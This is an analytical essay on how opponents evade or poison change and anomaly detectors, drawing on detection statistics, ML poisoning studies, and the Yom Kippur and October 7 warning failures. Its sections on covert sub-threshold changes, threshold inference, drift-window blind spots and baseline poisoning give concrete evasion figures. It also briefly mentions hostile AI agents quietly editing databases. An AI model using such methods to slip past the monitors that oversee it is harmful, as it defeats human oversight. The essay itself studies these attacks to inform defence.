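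Comparing each sector with its own past avoids part of the error. A CUSUM on sector B alone, tuned for a tripling and with one false alarm per 1,000 months, would take four or five months to detect the rise from 1 record a month to 3. This works only while collection in B stays the same. If the patrol moved there, records would jump from 1 to 5 even with no extra crossings, so the detector needs data on where the patrols were. If the shares of crossings that the patrol and the locals usually notice are known, an analyst can also divide each count by the matching share, which gives 10 crossings in both sectors. To measure those shares, the force can send the patrol to a randomly chosen sector every few months. The patrol then finds fewer crossings when the forecast is right, but where it collects data does not depend on the forecast.

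## How an opponent can fool the detector

In the border example, the software underrated sector B by accident, because it had sent its only patrol to sector A. An opponent can cause such errors deliberately. It can hide a change, poison the baseline (feed the system chosen data so that it learns a false picture of normal behaviour), or fake a change so that the observer overreacts or watches the wrong place.

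### Changes too small to notice

Lorden's formula, in which CUSUM's delay grows only with the logarithm of the false-alarm interval γ, assumes that the opponent doesn't adapt the change to the detector. *Quickest Change Detection in Continuous-Time in Presence of a Covert Adversary* (Ramtin, Nain and Towsley, 2025) analyses an opponent who knows γ and chooses the size of the change accordingly. It uses a continuous signal with steady random noise, for which the fuller formulas given earlier for interval and delay are exact.

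Let μ (mu) be the size of the change, in standard deviations of one day's noise. The delay depends on the product γμ²:

- If γμ² is large, the delay is about 2 × log(γμ²) / μ², a refined version of Lorden's result.
- If the opponent shrinks μ in step with 1/√γ, the delay becomes a fixed share of γ. When μ is exactly 1/√γ, the share is 56%.
- If μ shrinks faster than that, the delay approaches γ itself, so the detector takes as long to report the real change as to raise a false alarm.

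To gain the extra time, the opponent must do less harm each day. The table applies the formulas to the Japanese breach reports, with a normal rate of 6.6 a day, daily noise of about 2.6 and a false-alarm interval of 1,000 days. It treats the daily counts as a continuous signal and assumes a CUSUM tuned to exactly the change that occurs. A real detector, tuned for a larger rise, would do worse.

| Extra attacks per day | Average days until the alarm | Extra attacks before the alarm |
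|---|---|---|
| 2.6 | 10 | 27 |
| 1.3 | 31 | 40 |
| 0.5 | 111 | 57 |
| 0.26 | 243 | 62 |
| 0.08 | 564 | 46 |
| 0.026 | 819 | 21 |

The total harm peaks near the fourth row. In general, by the formulas, the most harmful change is about 3.3 / √γ, and the delay is then roughly γ/4. The total harm from that change grows in proportion to √γ, whereas for a fixed change it grows only with log γ, so the false-alarm interval matters much more against this opponent. Cutting the interval from 1,000 days to 250 shortens the delay for a large fixed change by only about a fifth, but it halves the maximum harm a hidden opponent can do.

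Hiding helps an opponent only if small amounts of harm add up. In their 2026 paper on separate observations, Ramtin and colleagues allow for this by letting harm be any increasing function of the divergence between the old and new regimes. If harm is proportional to the divergence, which grows with the square of the change, the total harm before the alarm falls steadily as the change shrinks, from 5.2 units in the first row of the table to 1.2 in the fourth. Stolen files are just as useful to a spy whether they arrive in a week or a year, and an army could bring up its fuel slowly, but an invasion at one tank a day would fail.

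A baseline that follows recent data makes it easier for an opponent to hide a gradual change. Suppose the average number of breach reports per day starts at 6.6 and rises by one every hundred days, and a detector compares the last 30 days with the 90 days before them. However long the rise continues, the two averages differ by only about 0.6 reports a day, or roughly one standard error. After a year the rate is above 10 a day, and a comparison with a fixed 90-day period from before the rise shows a gap of 3.5 a day, more than five standard errors. A fixed reference period is clearly better for detecting slow changes, provided the normal rate has not moved for innocent reasons.

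### Learning the detector's settings

To choose the most harmful change, an opponent needs to know γ or the threshold that produces it. *Inverse Quickest Change Detection* (Baba, Mishra and colleagues, 2026) simulates a target that works out a radar's settings from its behavior. The radar keeps updating the probability that a target has entered its coverage and changes its operating mode once that probability passes a threshold. The target knows when it entered and observes the mode changes imperfectly. It simulates 700 versions of the radar's calculation and gives more weight to those that fit what it observes.

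The target typically estimated the threshold to within about 8% of its true value. Not knowing the threshold at the start hardly delayed the target in recognizing that the radar had found it. In these runs the target already knew the statistics of the radar's signals, which a real target might not. But it did almost as well when it had to choose among 216 candidate models, and was noticeably slower only when it relied on a single wrong model.

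These results all come from simulation, and the study concerns when to take evasive action, not how to stay hidden for months. Still, a defender who reacts visibly to every alarm gives away information about the threshold. Baba and colleagues cite work on radars that disguise their own objectives. Such a radar presumably loses some performance, since it must sometimes act differently than it otherwise would.

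### Changes that fit the window

An opponent can also hide a large change by choosing its timing. Most drift detectors compare a window of current data with a window of reference data. *Adversarial Attacks for Drift Detection* (Hinder, Vaquet and Hammer, 2025) identifies the changes that each common arrangement of these windows misses, even with unlimited data.

Suppose an opponent launches the same number of drones every day, half of them armed and half decoys, in random order. It then switches to sending only armed drones in the first half of each week and only decoys in the second half, which doubles the number of armed drones on some days. A detector that compares the latest seven days with a reference month will miss this change, however sensitive its statistical test, because half the drones are armed in both periods.

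| Reference data | Change that the detector misses |
|---|---|
| The window just before the current one, of the same length | Any pattern that repeats once per window |
| A fixed early period | A pattern that repeats once per window and has the same average as the early period |
| Everything so far | Changes confined to the starting period, followed by a constant mix equal to that period's average |

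Using more recent reference data changes which patterns escape detection but doesn't remove the weakness. A detector that tests each feature separately can also miss a change in how the features occur together.

Hinder and colleagues tested artificial streams of 1,000 samples on five detectors with different reference windows. The results matched the theory with one exception. Each of the five kinds of stream escaped at least one detector, but none escaped all five. This supports running several baselines of different lengths together, since a change must then fall in the blind spot of every baseline to go undetected. Detectors that search for any change inside a single window avoid the problem. Hinder and colleagues also think the hidden streams may be numerically unstable and so hard to sustain in practice.

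Operators can also use a detector's blind spot, for example to ignore the weekly cycle of demand in a water network while looking for a leak. The researchers' detector flagged weekends when it used one-day windows, but mostly flagged the leak when the windows were exactly a week long, because each window then covered a full cycle.

### Moving the baseline

An opponent can mislead a detector that learns from incoming data by supplying some of that data. Kloft and Laskov (2010), in *Security Analysis of Online Centroid Anomaly Detection*, calculated how far an attacker can move a simple detector's baseline. The detector represents each web request as a point, takes the average of past points as the centre of normal behaviour, and raises an alarm for any point farther from the centre than a fixed radius. Accepted points update the centre. The attacker cannot alter stored data, but can send requests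 that the detector accepts and that pull the centre towards a planned attack, until the attack itself falls within the radius. The analysis assumes that the attacker knows the model exactly at every step.

Let d be the distance the centre has to move, in radii, and n the number of points in the average at the start. The attacker's task depends on the system's memory:

- With unlimited memory, the attacker needs at least n × (e^d − 1) points, because each new point counts for less than the one before.
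- With a window that always holds n points, the attacker needs only n × d.
- If the attacker supplies a share ν (nu) of the traffic and the window holds n points, the centre moves on average by no more than ν / (1 − ν), however long the attack lasts, because harmless traffic keeps pulling it back.

For n = 1,000, this gives:

| Distance to move the centre | Points needed, unlimited memory | Points needed, 1,000-point window | Share of traffic needed |
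|---|---|---|---|
| 0.18 radii | 197 | 180 | 15% |
| 1 radius | 1,718 | 1,000 | 50% |
| 2 radii | 6,389 | 2,000 | 67% |
| 3 radii | 19,086 | 3,000 | 75% |

Real attacks may be much closer to normal behaviour than those in the lower rows, where long memory looks like a strong defence. Kloft and Laskov measured 20 types of web attack against 2,950 recorded harmless requests, and the attacks lay only 0.06 to 0.18 radii outside the boundary. At those distances, unlimited memory raises the number of points an attacker needs by at most 10%. It also stops the baseline from following genuine changes, which is the reason for updating it.

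The attacker's share of the traffic mattered more. The calculated minimum share for the 20 attacks ranged from 5.5% to 15%. In a simulation of one attack with a calculated minimum of 15.2%, the attacker failed with 14% of the traffic and succeeded with 16%. The limit on how far the centre can move, ν / (1 − ν), does not depend on the window length, so a shorter window lets an attacker with a given share move the centre faster but no farther.

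This result assumes that the system keeps accepting all harmless traffic. In practice, as the centre moves, some harmless requests fall outside the radius and stop counting, which raises the attacker's share of the data that do count. Kloft and Laskov therefore added a rule that returns the system to a saved safe version and suspends updating if the false-positive rate rises above a set level. With a level of 0.5%, an attacker with 15% of the traffic can move the centre by at most 0.182 radii on average, close to the 0.176 in the simpler case. They suggest holding back new data, for example for 24 hours, and using them to estimate the false-positive rate before the model learns from them.

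The rule may freeze the baseline just when it needs to change, because genuine drift also raises the false-positive rate. A person then has to decide whether an attacker or a new work-from-home policy caused the increase.

The limit on an attacker's share of the data may not apply to military warning. Buying 15% of a busy website's traffic would be expensive, but a state that watches an opponent's army gets nearly all its data from that army. At a share of 90%, the formula allows the centre to move by nine radii. An independent reason to expect certain behaviour, such as an armoured invasion's need for fuel, would then have to limit how far the opponent can move the centre, as harmless traffic does on a website.

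### Why poisoning a water plant was hard

Physical laws provide that kind of reason in industrial plants. Kravchik and Shabtai (2020), in *Can't Boil This Frog*, tried to poison a detector using recordings from a scaled-down water treatment plant in Singapore. The detector was an autoencoder, a neural network that compresses sensor readings and rebuilds them, and it raised an alarm when the rebuilt readings differed too much from the originals. It retrained regularly on new data that had caused no alarm. The simulated attacker knew everything about the detector and could falsify a sensor's readings, for instance to make a tank that was about to overflow appear nearly empty.

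The researchers could not hide any of the ten attacks at full size, but they could hide four by scaling them down to between about a third and 70% of their original size. Adding two related sensors to the model prevented them from hiding three of the four. The fourth had needed no poisoning because the reduced attack was already too small to cause an alarm, and halving the alarm threshold exposed it. A water level is hard to fake when the model also includes the valves and pumps that fill and empty the tank.

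This is compatible with Kloft and Laskov's results because their web attacks lay just outside the normal range, while most of the plant attacks went far beyond any value seen in training. In the tests on artificial signals, hiding even a moderate attack could take more poisoned samples than there were training samples. The attacker also had to avoid false alarms on clean data.

The evidence is encouraging but narrow. It covers ten attacks and one type of network, and a successful poisoning may exist even where both search methods failed to find one. The researchers also left out five attacks because the sensors' normal behaviour had changed between the training and test recordings, so the model described those sensors poorly. The result therefore applies only to sensors with a stable baseline, and a detector may be easier to poison when the baseline changes.

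### Poisoning a classifier and its drift detector

A drift detector should make poisoning harder, because a malicious file then has to pass two tests. Yang, Lie and Papernot examined this in their August 2026 study of Windows programs and Android apps, using a neural-network classifier and either CADE or Transcendent as the drift detector. Analysts inspected the 500 most drifted files out of about 6,200 Windows programs or 4,100 Android apps. An attack counted as a success only if the classifier called the malware harmless and the drift detector left it out of those 500.

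The attacker knew 10% of the training data and built an imitation of the defender's models. It could add features to a file but not remove any, and it could safely change only 17 of the 2,381 Windows features. In the poisoning tests, it also added altered but harmless programs, correctly labeled, to the retraining data. The table gives success rates against the classifier alone, and the ranges cover three versions of the imitation model.

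| Attack | Smallest alteration | Largest alteration |
|---|---|---|
| Altering Windows malware | 78–79% | 96–100% |
| Altering Android malware | 71–72% | 95–99% |
| Poisoning the Windows training data | 74–86% | 91–100% |
| Poisoning the Android training data | 87–88% | over 99% |

On Windows, 100 poisoned programs in a training set of roughly 35,000 were enough for success rates of 87% to 100%.

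With a drift detector in place, altering malware more heavily or poisoning more samples could make the attack less successful. Large alterations got malware past the classifier but gave it combinations of features that were new to CADE, so CADE ranked it among the most drifted files. CADE's network also has to keep samples distinct enough to reconstruct them, so when many poisoned samples crowded the small region around typical harmless files, the network learned to place the poisoned ones farther away.

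The attacks' success depended heavily on the drift detector's design. Transcendent measures distance from the classifier's dividing line, so it can rate an extreme file far on the harmless side as normal. The attacks succeeded much more often when Transcendent used the classifier's own internal layer than when it used a separate network like CADE's. A second check adds little if it relies on the same representation as the first. The study's setup favoured the attacker in one respect, because every sample added in retraining was poisoned.

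An alarm from a drift detector doesn't identify poisoning, either. *Online AutoML* (2026) poisoned data from networks of connected devices and compared the poisoned samples with the alarms of EDDM, a relative of DDM. When the attacker supplied false labels, no alarm coincided with a poisoned sample. In one trial with added noise, one alarm in 24 coincided with a poisoned sample for one model, and one in two for another.

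Training labels are another weak point, because many malware detectors learn from the verdicts of antivirus products. *Weaponizing Ground Truth* (2026) found that an attacker could exploit files that such a product misclassifies. When the labels came from a single product, the attack got chosen malware classified as harmless and chosen harmless software classified as malware. Requiring several products to agree, as *LAMDA* did, should make this harder.

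### A fast baseline and a slow one

A system can run a fast-updating baseline beside a slow or frozen one and raise an alarm when either flags an event or when the two drift apart. Tests by Hinder and colleagues support this approach for hidden changes. None of the poisoning studies above tested it, but Kloft and Laskov's formulas give a rough estimate of its effect. With windows of 1,000 points for the fast baseline and 10,000 for the slow one, an attack 0.18 radii outside the boundary needs 180 poisoned points to get past the fast baseline and 1,800 to get past the slow one. The growing gap between the baselines is a warning while the attacker is still adding those points.

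A slow baseline only delays an attacker, because the limit set by the attacker's share of the traffic is the same for both windows. A frozen baseline can't move, but it becomes less accurate as normal behaviour changes. A sensible compromise is to replace the frozen baseline at intervals, after someone has checked the new data. An attacker could then poison the baseline only by getting data past that check.

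### Decoys and forged evidence

On 21 June 2025, American B-2 bombers left their base in Missouri. Some flew west over the Pacific, and flight trackers and news media followed them towards Guam. Seven others flew east with little radio traffic and bombed Iran's nuclear sites at Fordow and Natanz that night. The next morning, General Dan Caine, the chairman of the US Joint Chiefs of Staff, told reporters that the westbound group had been a decoy, known to only a few planners. He said that Iran's fighters had not taken off and that its missile batteries had apparently not seen the bombers. It is hard to tell how much the decoy contributed, because Israel had spent more than a week destroying Iran's air defences and Iran might have failed to intercept the bombers anyway.

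The decoy aircraft were real, and the reports about them were accurate. An observer would be misled only by treating a westward flight as evidence against a strike from another direction. Suppose, using invented numbers, that bombers make a conspicuous flight west on 2% of ordinary days and on 30% of days when a strike is coming from elsewhere, because planners like to use decoys. The flight then has a likelihood ratio of 15 in favour of a strike. The right response would have been to raise the alert in every direction and keep sensors on the eastern routes.

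The same analysis applies to forged reports. If an opponent forges a certain kind of report in a share f of quiet periods, the likelihood ratio of such a report cannot exceed 1/f, however convincing it looks. Suppose a genuine intercepted order turns up before 40% of attacks and, by honest error, in 2% of quiet periods, so its likelihood ratio is 20. If the opponent also plants a fake in 20% of quiet periods and before 20% of the attacks that produced no genuine order, the ratio drops to 2.4.

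Recent warnings about AI matter here because easier forgery raises f. Tucker (2026), in *AI-enabled deception threatens future operations, raises chances of large conflict*, reported in August that US officials consider the information environment "much less transparent" than in the past and expect AI to make it worse. According to InternetUA (2026), in *Військові США більше не знають, чому вірити*, a Ukrainian summary of that article, the head of US special operations, Admiral Frank Bradley, said that even their own headquarters had encountered AI-made hoaxes. Counterintelligence officials said that AI had made large-scale disinformation possible and that any digital trace might now be fake. These are judgements, and the officials gave no figure for f. Bradley also said that AI offers a large advantage because it can merge thousands of sources into one picture that updates almost every minute.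 An opponent who plants false information in one of those sources would benefit from the same speed.

Trusting recent data does the most harm when an opponent can manipulate it. If an opponent stages 12 extra crossings in one month, the three-month average in the border example rises from 2 to 6, just as it would after a real tripling, while a ten-year average barely moves. CUSUM can be just as easy to trigger, since 20 fake breach reports in one day would set off the one tuned to detect a doubling in Japan. Limiting how much any one day can add would help. If each day could add at most 3 points towards the threshold of 6.9, an alarm would take at least three days, but a genuine tenfold jump would also take three days to report instead of one. The studies above tested limits on what a model learns, but did not test this kind of limit on alarms.

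Independent sensors are a more general defence, with some experimental support from the water plant. They make f smaller. Suppose the opponent forges radio messages in one quiet period in five, and manages to fake matching satellite evidence in only one in ten of those periods. Both kinds of evidence then appear falsely together in one quiet period in 50, and the limit on the likelihood ratio rises from 5 to 50. An opponent that decides to deceive will forge every channel it can, so the second channel helps only to the extent that it is harder to forge.

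Bradley warned that hostile AI agents might get into the databases and quietly change the information there, which would defeat this arrangement. Ten sensors that are independent in the field no longer provide independent evidence once an intruder can edit the database that holds all their readings. Comparing the central record with copies kept at the sensors would expose the change, unless the intruder had changed the copies too.

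## Repeated false alarms as a weapon

An opponent can weaken a warning without forging anything, by repeating an alarming but harmless act until the observer stops treating it as a warning. This is called conditioning. The observer's reports are true, since troops did move and no attack followed. The base rate drawn from those reports is also accurate, but the opponent decides when it will stop being accurate. The attacks on Israel of 6 October 1973 and 7 October 2023 show how conditioning works and how much of it can happen without a plan.

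### Egypt, 1973

In April 1973 Ashraf Marwan, a son-in-law of the late President Nasser, warned the Mossad, Israel's foreign intelligence service, that Egypt would attack in mid-May. He was the Mossad's best source in Cairo. According to Brookings' *Enigma*, a history of Israel's intelligence failure that year, military intelligence told the cabinet that an attack was very unlikely. The army still called up some reserves and moved a few units forward, but Egypt did not attack that May.

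The exercise that accompanied the scare ended in May, but many Egyptian artillery units, the bridging equipment for crossing the Suez Canal, and the anti-aircraft missiles that covered part of the Sinai stayed in their forward positions. Egypt would have less to move the next time, and equipment that was alarming in April had come to look normal, much as planted data can shift a detector's baseline.

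The CIA's *President Nixon and the Role of Intelligence in the 1973 Arab-Israeli War* (2013), a collection of essays and declassified documents, also notes that the Israeli chief of staff, David Elazar, had predicted war in May and that the intelligence officers who disagreed gained credibility. Their correct prediction was only weak evidence of skill. Suppose, with invented numbers, that one war scare in 20 ends in war. An analyst who always predicts peace is right 95% of the time, and a skilled one perhaps 98%. A correct prediction of peace is then only 1.03 times as likely from the skilled analyst as from the one who always predicts peace.

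It is uncertain whether Egypt staged the May scare. According to an essay in the CIA collection, President Sadat orchestrated it and then repeated it with further troop concentrations. But a planned attack that Egypt postponed would have looked the same from Israel. Eli Zeira, who headed military intelligence, later concluded that Marwan was a double agent, which would make the false warning part of the deception. Most experts who have studied the evidence disagree, according to Brookings.

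The estimate of "low probability" rested on a theory that Israeli officers called the concept. According to this theory, the Arab states would not start a war they could not win, and Egypt would wait until it had long-range bombers and Scud missiles. Marwan had supplied the part about weapons. After April he reported that Sadat now thought anti-aircraft missiles were enough cover for a five-mile advance into the Sinai, and in August the Soviet Union also delivered Scuds. Sadat's aims were also smaller than the theory allowed for. Brookings' *The fog of certainty* explains that holding some territory for a few days could be enough to make the superpowers force both sides to negotiate.

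On 1 October Egypt began an exercise called Tahrir 41, which its newspapers said would last until the 7th. It called up reserves, cancelled leave and moved ammunition forward to the canal. The exercise was cover for an attack, but almost none of the participants knew. Of 4,000 captured soldiers Israel later surveyed, only one had known on 3 October that war would start on the 6th, and 95% found out only on the morning of the attack. Because the soldiers believed they were on an exercise, any intercepted conversations between them would have sounded like one.

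On 3 October Aryeh Shalev, the head of research at military intelligence, told Prime Minister Golda Meir that the Egyptian build-up was an exercise. He reminded her that his service had been right in May, and judged the risk of war to be low.

### Syria, 1973

The evidence from the Golan Heights, where Israel faced Syria, did not resemble the previous scare. Aerial photographs showed 850 Syrian tanks in forward positions, up from 250 six months before, and 31 air-defence batteries, up from 2 in May. Harmless exercises at the old strength are weak evidence that a deployment with more than three times as many tanks is also harmless.

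Shalev separately presumed that the Syrian buildup came from fear of an Israeli attack, because Israeli pilots had shot down 13 Syrian fighters on 13 September. This explains the missile batteries fairly well, though part of that increase may have been new equipment, since many of Syria's missiles had arrived from the Soviet Union only that summer. It explains the 600 extra tanks less well, although an army that fears an attack also puts tanks on its border.

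Israeli analysts also assumed that Syria would not fight without Egypt, so if Egypt was only exercising, Syria could not be about to attack, however many tanks it moved. They therefore let ambiguous evidence from the canal override stronger evidence from the Golan. By the same assumption, they should have taken signs of a Syrian attack as signs that the Egyptian exercise was not really an exercise. King Hussein of Jordan had made the connection on 25 September, when he told Meir that the Syrian army was in position to attack and that he thought Egypt would join in.

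On 5 October Soviet aircraft began evacuating the families of Soviet diplomats and advisers from Egypt and Syria. Israel intercepted a call in which Iraq's ambassador in Moscow said the Soviets expected an imminent attack. Israeli military intelligence still reported a "low probability" of war. That night Marwan told the head of the Mossad in London that war would start the next day at 6 p.m. The warning reached Israel at 3:40 a.m., and the attack came on both fronts at 2 p.m. Israel had planned on at least two days' notice, because reservists made up 80% of its army.

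### The twenty-first exercise

Suppose, with invented numbers, that Egypt had held 20 exercises at the canal and none had turned into an attack. A simple estimate, Laplace's rule of succession, puts the chance that the next one will be an attack at

(past attacks + 1) / (past exercises + 2) = 1/22

That is 4.5%, or odds of 1 to 21. The table shows what new evidence does to it.

| Evidence | Odds of an attack | Chance of an attack |
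|---|---|---|
| Twenty harmless exercises | 1 to 21 | 4.5% |
| Plus one sign ten times likelier before an attack | 10 to 21 | 32% |
| Plus three independent signs, each five times likelier | 125 to 21 | 86% |
| Plus the same three signs, when one cause produces them all | 5 to 21 | 19% |

Twenty harmless cases are a small sample, so moderately strong evidence should move the estimate a long way. Laplace's rule does push the estimate towards attack, because it starts by treating every level of risk as equally likely. An analyst who put the starting chance of attack at 1 in 100 would get 9% in the second row and 56% in the third.

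The last two rows differ in whether the signs are independent. On the Egyptian front they mostly were not. A large exercise involves reservists, cancelled leave and forward ammunition, so an analyst who has seen one of these learns little more from the other two. Multiplying was more justified for the evidence from elsewhere, because an exercise at the canal gives Syria no reason to move 600 tanks and Moscow no reason to fly families home.

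Even these signs could share a harmless cause. If Egypt, Syria and the Soviet Union all expected an Israeli strike, that would explain the deployments and the evacuation. The analyst therefore has to ask how probable the whole set of signs is under the best single harmless explanation. Shalev explained each front separately, as an exercise in Egypt and fear of attack in Syria. Each explanation was plausible, but if each had a one-in-five chance of being true and they were unrelated, the chance that both were true would be only one in 25.

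### Gaza, 2023

The Hamas attack of 7 October 2023 killed nearly 1,200 people. Helm (2026) reports in *Will Israelis ever find out what failures led to October 7 rampage?* that Israel was still waiting for a state commission of inquiry three years later. The evidence therefore comes mostly from the security services' inquiries into themselves and from journalists' reports about those inquiries.

The best-known sign was the activation of Israeli SIM cards in Gaza, most of which belonged to the Nukhba, Hamas's elite force. The Shin Bet, Israel's domestic security agency, could see when Hamas switched them on. Its inquiry counted about 45 activated devices by 5 October, compared with 38 during the autumn holidays of 2022 and 37 during Ramadan in 2023 (Israel Hayom, 2025). Michigan Public's *What went wrong?* (2025) instead places the 45 activations between the evening of 5 October and two hours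 before the attack. It says agents discounted them because a similar number of cards had been activated at the same time a year earlier.

As a count, 45 was unremarkable. If activations came at random with an average of 37.5, about one occasion in eight would produce 45 or more, so no sensible detector would have raised an alarm over the difference. (An earlier article, Ilnai (2024), in *'The errors didn't begin on Oct. 7'*, described the number as far larger than before, which the inquiry's figures do not bear out.)

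The larger problem was how officers had classified the earlier cases. They remembered the two previous activations as exercises, but the Shin Bet later learned that Hamas had considered attacking both times, so the cases that reassured everyone were probably near misses. Even if both are counted as non-attacks, Laplace's rule gives a 1-in-4 chance that the next activation is an attack, because two cases are so few. Officers may have felt they had a longer record because they told each other that such activity occurred every few weeks, but that is a different reference class, which includes activations of any size.

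More signs arrived during the night. The table gives the explanations reported in Ynet's *Hamas used emoji code ahead of Oct. 7 attack, report reveals* and *There were 5 warning signs the night before the Hamas invasion*, along with details that military censors cleared for Eyal and Ben Kimon's *October 7* (2026).

| Sign on the night of 6–7 October | Officers' explanation |
|---|---|
| Dozens of SIM cards came on | This happened every few weeks |
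| "Movements" inside Hamas | Hamas feared an Israeli assassination after a leak from a cabinet meeting |
| More unusual activity about an hour later | Routine checks |
| Rocket units moved and anti-tank units changed their deployment | Mostly that similar incidents had happened before |
| Mohammed Deif, Hamas's military chief, entered an underground shelter | Mostly that similar incidents had happened before |

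Eyal and Ben Kimon report that officers assessed the signs individually, and the usual criticism is that nobody added them up. That was hard to do because a single harmless explanation, that Hamas was bracing for an Israeli strike, covers nearly everything in the table, and Hamas documents later showed that it did fear one. If one alert produced all five signs, they count as little more than one. For illustration, if each sign were three times as likely before an attack as at other times, five independent signs would multiply the odds of an attack by 243, while five signs from one alert would multiply them by only 3. The real signs were probably somewhere between these two cases. But even a factor of 3 would not justify the view that the likelihood of an attack within hours was almost zero, which the head of Southern Command passed on to the chief of staff in a call that Ilnai (2026) describes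 in *The secret mechanism that left the IDF asleep on Oct. 7*.

Some of the reassurance came from the absence of an expected sign. Southern Command's warning model for a Nukhba raid relied mainly on the fighters' phones vanishing from the network as they went down into tunnels near the border. The phones stayed visible. The fighters were following their usual routine because, as in Egypt, almost none of them knew an attack was coming. They received their orders at about 4 a.m., at prayers in the mosques, and then crossed the border above ground. The visible phones were strong evidence against a raid through tunnels but almost no evidence against a raid above ground.

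Unit 8200, the army's signals intelligence unit, had also stopped listening to Hamas's field operatives well before the war. Israel National News' *October 7th massacre* (2026) reports that Major General Roni Numa, who is investigating how the army handled Hamas's invasion plan, was shocked to find that some officers had believed speech-to-text software could replace Arabic experts.

The most damaging gap was that Southern Command's list of possibilities did not include a large-scale invasion. The Jerusalem Post's *Timeline of key intelligence failures leading up to October 7* gives the three discussed at midnight as a minor attack, a drill and a local raid by at most dozens of fighters. The chief of staff, Herzi Halevi, wrote himself a note not to assume it was nothing, then worried about one beach and one tunnel. Planners had expected an invasion at up to eight points on the border, while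 Hamas had more than 60 attack routes, as DW reported. Yet Israel had obtained versions of the invasion plan in 2018 and 2022. Evidence cannot raise the probability of a scenario that nobody has listed. Brookings recommends that analysts always keep a second, fully developed theory in reserve and direct some collection towards it, which would at least give such a scenario a starting probability.

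Hamas had also changed what Israel regarded as normal. Ilnai quotes a source who saw one Hamas truck driving along the fence, then ten, and eventually 30 every morning, until everyone got used to them. The Gaza Division later concluded that protests at the border had been part of a deception that let Hamas watch how troops reacted and how they lowered their alert when a protest ended. Even so, IDA, an American defence research institute, writes that many junior analysts and border lookouts correctly warned of a large attack and that their superiors ignored them.

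The SIM card activations conditioned Israel by accident, but as effectively as deliberate deception would have. Hamas did not know that Israel treated them as a sign of a raid, so it cannot have staged them to make Israel discount the signal.

### An opponent who builds trust first

Game theory explains why a hostile opponent might behave harmlessly for years. In *Reputation and Imperfect Information* (1982), the economists David Kreps and Robert Wilson studied a chain store that faces one potential competitor after another. A price war would cost an ordinary store more than it gains, but competitors cannot rule out that the store is a tough one that always fights. An ordinary store would fight early challengers because a reputation for toughness keeps later ones away. The reputation is worth less as fewer challengers remain, so the store becomes more likely to give in.

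By the same logic, an army with aggressive plans imitates a peaceful one for as long as the observer's trust is worth more than an attack today. Christopher Phelan's *Public Trust and Government Betrayal* (2006) models a situation closer to this case, in which citizens cannot tell whether their government is trustworthy or opportunistic, and the government's type can change over time. An opportunistic government may keep its promises for a while to build trust and then exploit it. The timing must be unpredictable, because citizens who knew the date would protect themselves beforehand. After a betrayal, trust recovers only gradually.

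A harmless exercise is thus evidence of peaceful intentions only to the extent that a hostile opponent might have used it to attack. Suppose there is initially a 10% chance that the opponent is hostile. The table shows the chance of hostility after 20 harmless exercises, depending on how patient a hostile opponent would be.

| Behaviour of a hostile opponent | Chance that this opponent is hostile after 20 harmless exercises |
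|---|---|
| Attacks in any given exercise with probability 20% | 0.1% |
| Attacks in any given exercise with probability 5% | 3.8% |
| Plans all along to attack in the 21st | 10% |

In the last row, the observer learned nothing from the 20 quiet exercises. The chance that the next one is an attack is 10%, more than twice what Laplace's rule gives. A sign with a likelihood ratio of 10 raises that chance to 53%, compared with 32% under Laplace's rule.

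An analyst cannot simply assume that the last row applies. Someone who suspects every opponent of unlimited patience will learn nothing from peace, and most armies that hold regular exercises are not using them to disguise an attack. It helps to check what each exercise leaves behind. If the troops go home with their equipment, the opponent has spent money without getting closer to being ready to attack. If the guns and bridges stay near the front, as they did in Egypt in May 1973, each exercise has shortened the preparation for an attack. Phelan's assumption that types change also matters, because Sadat switched to a plan for a limited war during 1972, and any earlier exercises reflected a strategy he had since given up.

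### Signs that are too costly to fake

A sign is useful against a patient opponent if the opponent would find it hard to show repeatedly without attacking. An exercise is fairly easy to repeat, since armies have to train anyway, and driving a convoy along a fence is easier still. The Soviet evacuation in 1973 was expensive and embarrassing, and the people who ordered it had not agreed to take part in anyone's deception. Sadat complained bitterly about it afterwards.

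The invented numbers give an idea of how much an evacuation matters as evidence. If none of the 20 harmless exercises included an evacuation, Laplace's rule puts the chance of an evacuation during a harmless exercise at 1 in 22. If the Soviets would evacuate before 80% of attacks, the likelihood ratio is about 18, and an evacuation alone raises the chance of an attack from 4.5% to 46%.

But it began only a day before the war, and Israel needed two days' warning. This timing is probably typical, because an attacker who knows that a step will reveal the plan delays it as long as possible. The most reliable signs therefore leave the least time to act on them.

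In 2023 hardly any of the warning signs took much effort to produce. Fighters who attack on foot and in pickup trucks need few preparations that a satellite can see, and moving a commander into a shelter is easy. The SIM cards were valuable because an opponent has no motive to fake a sign that it does not know anyone is watching. A secret source can therefore stay reliable even if the act it reveals is easy to perform.

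That value depended on secrecy, so Israel was reluctant to use the source. Ilnai describes the tracking operation as an investment of many years. On the night of the attack, senior officers told their subordinates to avoid any visible preparation, partly to protect the source and partly because they feared Hamas would misread it and escalate. After 1973, Israel's Agranat Commission of inquiry had criticised Zeira for holding back secret listening devices in Egypt for a similar reason. It wrote that sources lose all value if concern for their survival outweighs the willingness to use them.

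### Hindsight and the cost of reacting every time

The right signs are easy to pick out once the outcome is known. The American post-mortem of December 1973, quoted in the CIA collection, found the evidence of a coming war "plentiful, ominous, and often accurate", but warned that what seemed clear by then could not have seemed so clear beforehand. In *Analysis, War, and Decision: Why Intelligence Failures Are Inevitable* (1978), the political scientist Richard Betts went further and argued that ambiguous evidence is the normal condition and that reforms which prevent one kind of error tend to cause another. An organisation that becomes more sensitive to threats raises more false alarms, which then make people less sensitive again.

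An opponent who notices what triggers a defender's alerts could trigger them on purpose to wear the defender out. In the invented Israeli example, mobilising at every exercise would have meant 21 mobilisations for one war, in a country whose reservists had civilian jobs. In 2023, a full alert every time Hamas switched on its SIM cards, say every three weeks, would have meant about 17 a year. False alarms also have consequences. Some months before October 2023, Ilnai reports, the commander of the Gaza Division put the whole sector on high alert over an expected attack, with special forces in ambush positions and helicopters overhead. Nothing happened, and on the night of 6 October the same commander did not raise the alert.

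The earlier alert may not have been a false alarm, though. A group that sees helicopters over its planned route may well go home. If it does, a successful warning is recorded as a false alarm, which makes the base rate too low and the analysts too sceptical. The same doubt applies to May 1973.

Some of these judgements were also made before the outcome. The lieutenant colonel who ran the Jordan desk in Israeli military intelligence concluded from Hussein's warning in September 1973 that war with both Egypt and Syria was near, and his superior called him an alarmist. Such cases are less convincing than they look, because any large organisation has people who predict disaster, and historians look up the ones who were right. Even Marwan, the best source, had been wrong in the spring. A fair test would need a count of the dissenting warnings that proved wrong, which neither the American collection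 nor the Israeli inquiries provides.

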